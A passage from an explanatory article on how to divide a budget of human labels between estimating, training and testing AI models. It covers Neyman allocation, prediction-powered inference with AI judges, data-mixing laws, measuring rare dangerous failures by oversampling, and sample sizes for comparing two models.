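| 50 and 50 | 0.0002 | 0.0032 | 0.0034 |
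| 20 and 80 | 0.0005 | 0.0020 | 0.0025 |
| 5 and 95 | 0.0020 | 0.0017 | 0.0037 |

With 50 labels on each task, one more label reduces the variance 16 times as much on the second task as on the first. With 20 labels on the first task and 80 on the second, one more label reduces the variance equally on either task, so moving labels in either direction increases the total variance. An even split would need 136 labels instead of 100 to match that total variance. But a developer who overestimates the difference between the tasks can do worse than an even split, as the last row shows.

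If labels for the second task cost four times as much as labels for the first, the rule gives the second task twice as many labels as the first instead of four times as many. The second task then receives 89% of the budget.

### When nobody knows the spreads

A developer rarely knows the spreads before collecting labels. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) propose learning them as labels come in, while using AI predictions to reduce the number of human labels each task needs.

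They build on *prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. An AI model predicts the human verdict on a large number of cases, people judge a small random sample of them, and the difference between the two corrects the AI's average:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{AI average on all cases} + \text{average of (human} - \text{AI) on the sample}$$

Suppose an AI judge approves 80% of 100,000 customer support replies. People check 100 of them at random and approve 74, while the AI judge approved 82 of the same 100. Subtracting the 8-point difference from 80% gives an estimate of 72%. If the two disagreed on 12 of the 100 replies, this estimate is about as precise as one from 170 human verdicts without AI. The estimate can be accurate even if the AI judge is badly biased, because the sample measures the bias. But the more the difference between AI and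 human verdicts varies from reply to reply, the more replies people have to check for the same precision.

Ye and colleagues use a later version that multiplies the AI predictions by a number between 0 and 1, estimated from the labels. If the predictions are useless, the multiplier is 0 and the estimate is the ordinary average of the human labels. The variance that remains after this correction, $A_q$, replaces $\sigma_q^2$ in Neyman's rule.

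To learn $A_q$ for every task, their method starts with a few labels on each (three in the experiments) and sends each further label to the task with the highest value of

$$\frac{w_q\,(\hat A_q + \text{bonus}_q)}{c_q\,n_q^2}$$

Here $\hat A_q$ is the current estimate of $A_q$, $n_q$ is the number of labels so far, and $w_q = W_q^2$ is the weight on the task's squared error. Without the bonus, and with equal weights and costs, a task with an estimate of 0.16 and 40 labels scores 0.0001, while a task with an estimate of 0.01 and 5 labels scores 0.0004. The second task gets the next label, even though its verdicts vary less, because it has so few labels.

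The bonus keeps the rule from neglecting tasks that look easy by luck. On a yes-or-no question where 20% of people would say no, three people all give the same answer about half the time, which makes the estimated spread zero. Without a bonus, the question might never get another label. The bonus is large when a task has few labels and shrinks as they accumulate. Statisticians call this an *upper-confidence* rule because it treats each spread as if it were near the top of its plausible range. A developer can also apply it in batches, updating the scores once a day.

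In tests on 100 simulated questions, the method matched the error of an even division with up to 22.7% fewer human labels. Both methods used the AI correction, so the reduction came only from how the labels were divided among questions. On a real survey of 68 questions with over 2,000 respondents, where GPT-4.1-mini predicted each person's answers, the method needed at most 4.5% fewer labels. With fewer than about 1,650 labels in total, or 24 per question, the even division was more accurate.

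There was less to gain in the real survey. The highest $A_q$ was about ten times the lowest, so Neyman's rule would give the hardest question only about three times as many labels as the easiest. The AI predictions did not help on 26 of the 68 questions. The early losses came mainly from yes-or-no questions. When the first answers to one happened to be nearly unanimous, its estimated spread fell and it got few further labels while its average was still wrong.

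Ye and colleagues also made up weights and costs for the survey questions, since they had no real ones. When importance, cost and difficulty all varied, the method's error was up to 40% lower than that of an even division. A developer with similar tasks at similar prices can divide the labels evenly and lose little. The method is more useful when some labels come from crowd workers and others from specialists, or when a few tasks matter far more than the rest.

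### Training needs a different rule

All of this is about estimating how good the model is, and a label that helps with estimation can be nearly worthless for training. If a task consists of known toss-ups, such as jokes that half of people find funny, the spread is as large as it can be, so Neyman's rule assigns it many labels even though they teach the model almost nothing. Conversely, if a model fails 98% of the problems in some programming language, the spread is only 0.14, so a few labels are enough to measure the failure rate, but teaching the model the language might take thousands.

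For training, the developer needs to know how quickly each task improves with more data, and how much data for one task helps with another. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, estimate both with this formula for the loss on task $i$:

$$L_i = C_i\left(N_i + k_i\,(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}\right)^{-\beta_i} + E_i$$

$N_i$ is the amount of data for the task and $N$ is the total. The term with $k_i$ converts data from other tasks into an equivalent amount for this one. $E_i$ is the loss that no amount of data removes, and $\beta_i$ sets how fast the remaining loss falls as data grows. The researchers fit the formula by training on a small, even mixture, then changing one task's data at a time to a third, half, double and triple its original amount. With three tasks, that takes 13 short training runs.

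In an example with Llama 3.2 3B, the tasks were following instructions, math and code. According to the fitted curves, using ten times as much data for a task removes about 11% of the avoidable loss on instructions and 9% on math. Instruction data also improved the other two tasks, perhaps because math and code problems are also written as instructions. In controlled tests, the loss on each task with the method's splits was on average only 0.66% higher than with the best splits found by exhaustive search.

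The best split changed with the size of the budget, so proportions from a small pilot may not suit a large project. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) makes the same point about pre-training text. Performance on quick-to-learn subjects stops improving early, and the slow ones then account for most of the remaining error. Both papers measure data in tokens and assume every token costs the same. A developer buying human labels would have to divide each expected improvement by the price of the labels that produce it.

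The same reasoning applies to kinds of case within a task. Suppose every kind is equally hard to learn, and the avoidable error on each is proportional to $n^{-p}$, where $n$ is its number of labels. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) shows that the split with the lowest average error then gives uncommon kinds more than their natural share. A kind that makes up a fraction $\gamma$ of cases should get labels in proportion to $\gamma^{1/(1+p)}$. With two kinds and $p = 1$, a kind that makes up 10% of cases should get 25% of the labels, because its first labels reduce error more than the last labels on the common kind.

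*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) cites several cases where adding data from a subgroup hardly changed the model's accuracy on it. The paper proposes that the effect depends on how differently the model represents the subgroup internally. If a model represents medical questions from nurses and from patients in much the same way, labels on one group's questions will also help train it for the other's. Adding a small batch of labels and then testing on that subgroup would show whether more labels are worth buying.

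### What an average does to rare failures

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one case out of 10,000 and makes a minor formatting error in 1% of cases. Eliminating the dangerous answers improves average accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, while eliminating the formatting errors improves it by 1 point, so a developer who minimizes average error will value the formatting fix 100 times as much. The dangerous answers take priority only if the developer weights errors by the harm they do. If a dangerous answer is 1,000 times as bad as a formatting error, eliminating the dangerous answers is worth ten times as much as eliminating the formatting errors.

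Neyman allocation has the same problem. If a task fails once in 10,000 cases, its pass/fail labels have a standard deviation of only about 0.01, so the rule would give it a fortieth as many labels as an equally weighted task that fails 20% of the time. Three thousand labels would measure the rare rate with a standard error of about 0.00018, which is small in absolute terms but nearly twice the rate itself.

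At a million requests a day, this failure would happen about 100 times daily. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with more than a billion people running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times.

Random labeling is a poor way to find such failures, just as it is when auditing an AI judge. On average, 3,000 random cases contain only 0.3 of them. A developer who sees none in $n$ cases can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about $3/n$. For 3,000 cases, that bound is 1 in 1,000, ten times the true rate.

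The formula from Rolf and colleagues suggests a better number of labels. With $p = 1$, a kind of case that occurs once in 10,000 should get about 1% of the labels, or 30 out of 3,000, even if mistakes on it are no worse than other mistakes. If they are 100 times as bad, it should get about 9%, or 270. These figures are rough, since the formula holds only once a kind has enough labels for its error to fall predictably. But the two label counts are 100 and 900 times what random sampling would provide, so the developer has to look for these cases on purpose.

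### Oversampling and what it costs

To measure a rare failure, developers usually use a simple automated filter, such as a keyword search or a small classifier, to pick out cases where the failure is more likely. People then judge many of these cases and fewer of the rest. To estimate the overall failure rate, the developer weights each judged case by the number of cases it represents.

Consider an invented pool of a million cases with 100 dangerous answers. A filter flags 10,000 cases, which include 90 of the 100. The developer has people judge 2,000 flagged cases and 1,000 others:

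| Part of the pool | Cases | Dangerous answers | Cases judged | Expected finds | Weight of each judged case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 90 | 2,000 | 18 | 5 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 990 |

With the same 3,000 judgments, reviewers now find 18 dangerous answers on average instead of 0.3. That is enough to see what the answers have in common and start training against them. Each has a weight of 5, so the estimate for the flagged part is 90 dangerous answers, give or take about 20.

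The drawback is a less precise estimate for the unflagged rest of the pool. About 99% of the time, the 1,000 unflagged cases sampled contain no failure, and the estimate misses the ten in that part of the pool. Otherwise, one turns up and adds 990 to the estimate, so the estimate for the unflagged part is right on average but hardly ever close. If the 1,000 cases contain no failures, the developer can rule out only a rate above about 3 in 1,000 there, a weaker guarantee than 3,000 random cases with no failures would give. The 3,000 judgments also measure everyday quality less precisely, only about as well as 1,020 random ones would if quality varies about equally in both parts.

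Training needs different weights from those in the table, which would make a flagged case count about 1/200 as much as an unflagged one. That would restore the natural frequencies, and the failure would again look unimportant in the average. A developer who wants to prevent the failure should multiply the weights by its severity. Very uneven weights also make training less stable, because a few cases dominate. Rolf and colleagues found that reweighting a badly divided dataset can help, but less than collecting a well-divided one.

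A filter finds only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to look for. Some newer methods instead steer the model towards failing. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly pauses a batch of unfinished responses and puts more of the sampling budget into those that seem to be heading for the failure. The method produces more bad responses for people to study and tracks the weights needed to estimate how often they would normally occur, but it still requires a definition of the failure. Other methods search for prompts that trigger a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest targets these searches often find no prompt and the estimated rate drops to zero, so an unsuccessful search is only weak evidence that the failure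 doesn't occur.

### Dividing labels among groups of people

When people want different things from a model, the division of labels also determines whose preferences it learns accurately. Ding and colleagues, whose AI judge predicted preferences from personal profiles, wrote this choice into the objective. Their method buys the human labels that most increase

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i + 0.5)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

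$U_i$ measures how accurately the training labels represent person $i$, from 0 to 1. The weight $w_i$ lets a developer favor a designated group, such as the students a tutoring program is meant for. When $\rho = 1$, an improvement counts the same whoever receives it. Lower values of $\rho$ favor people whose preferences the labels represent badly.

In the experiments, the designated group was a random tenth of the people, and human labels covered 20% of comparisons. Doubling the group's weight with $\rho = 1$ raised the accuracy of its labels by 9 to 10 percentage points. It also gave the group over a third of the human labels, and accuracy fell both on average and for the worst-represented tenth of people. Keeping the doubled weight but setting $\rho = -5$, which adds some concern for the worst off, limited the loss to everybody else. The group still gained about 4 points over equal treatment,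 while the overall average fell by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

These differences almost vanished after training. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues compared four combinations of priorities, the trained models' accuracy differed by at most 0.13 points, whether measured for everyone, for the worst-represented tenth or for the designated group. Choosing more informative comparisons mattered more, improving accuracy by at least 0.37 points over random choice. The priorities may have made little difference because a model trained on everyone's labels at once can apply much of what it learns about one person to others. They might matter more for groups whose preferences have less in common.

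There is little evidence from real people. Thirteen raters ranked responses from four models by how well they suited a person described in a profile, not by the raters' own preferences. The model trained with 20% correct labels had about the same average rank as the one trained with all correct labels (2.30 and 2.31), although the fully labeled model came first more often.

Ding and colleagues' models are given a profile of each person, so they can learn that two people want different answers. A model without this information has to learn a single compromise, which can shift depending on how many labels come from each group. If 30% of users prefer short answers and 70% prefer long ones, buying equal numbers of labels from both groups makes opinion look evenly split. The developer should then reweight the labels to match each group's actual share of users, unless the aim is to give the smaller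 group more say.

### How much to hold back for checking

After training, people still have to find out whether the new model is better than the old one. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for comparing two models. If people prefer the better model's response with probability $0.5 + \delta$, the number of judgments needed is about

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

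This gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of announcing one when the models are equally good. For a developer with 5,000 judgments in total, that means:

| True win rate of the better model | Judgments needed | Share of a 5,000-judgment budget |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 52% | 6,575 | More than all of it |
| 55% | 1,052 | 21% |
| 56% | 731 | 15% |
| 60% | 263 | 5% |
| 70% | 66 | 1% |

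The number of test cases needed doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so no fixed percentage is right for every project. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the example of a small dataset, of a size seen in medicine, where holding back 15% leaves 18 cases, about three of which should be positive. By chance there might be only one, and a model that missed it but got the rest right would still score 94%.

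Lee's formula counts only judgments that pick a winner. If raters call 30% of comparisons a tie, getting 731 decisive judgments takes about 1,040 comparisons. Lee suggests estimating $\delta$ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, but a pilot that small gives little information about close contests. With 50 judgments and a 56% win rate, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. It is safer to decide in advance what improvement would justify releasing the new model, and budget enough judgments to detect it.

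Optimizing how test judgments are divided among types of prompt helps less when comparing two models than it does in surveys. Lee proves that when the difference between the models is spread thinly over many types of prompt, no strategy does much better than testing each type in proportion to how often it occurs. Neyman's rule gives nearly the same allocation, because in a close contest the verdicts on every type are almost evenly split, so their standard deviations are all near 0.5. Concentrating on a few types helps only if the models differ mainly on those.

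A developer who wants a separate result for each task or group needs enough comparisons for each. In a random test of 731 comparisons, a group that makes up 10% of users contributes about 73, enough to detect a win rate of 69% but not 56%. Checking five tasks separately for a 56% win rate takes about 3,650 comparisons.

Developers should reserve money, rather than finished labels, for judging the new model's responses, because those responses don't exist until training ends. Labels that guide decisions during training, such as when to stop, can't also serve as the final test. A win rate also doesn't measure rare failures. To claim with 95% confidence that a dangerous answer occurs less than once in 1,000 cases, a developer must judge about 3,000 random cases and find none. That is four times as many judgments as it takes to detect a 56% win rate.
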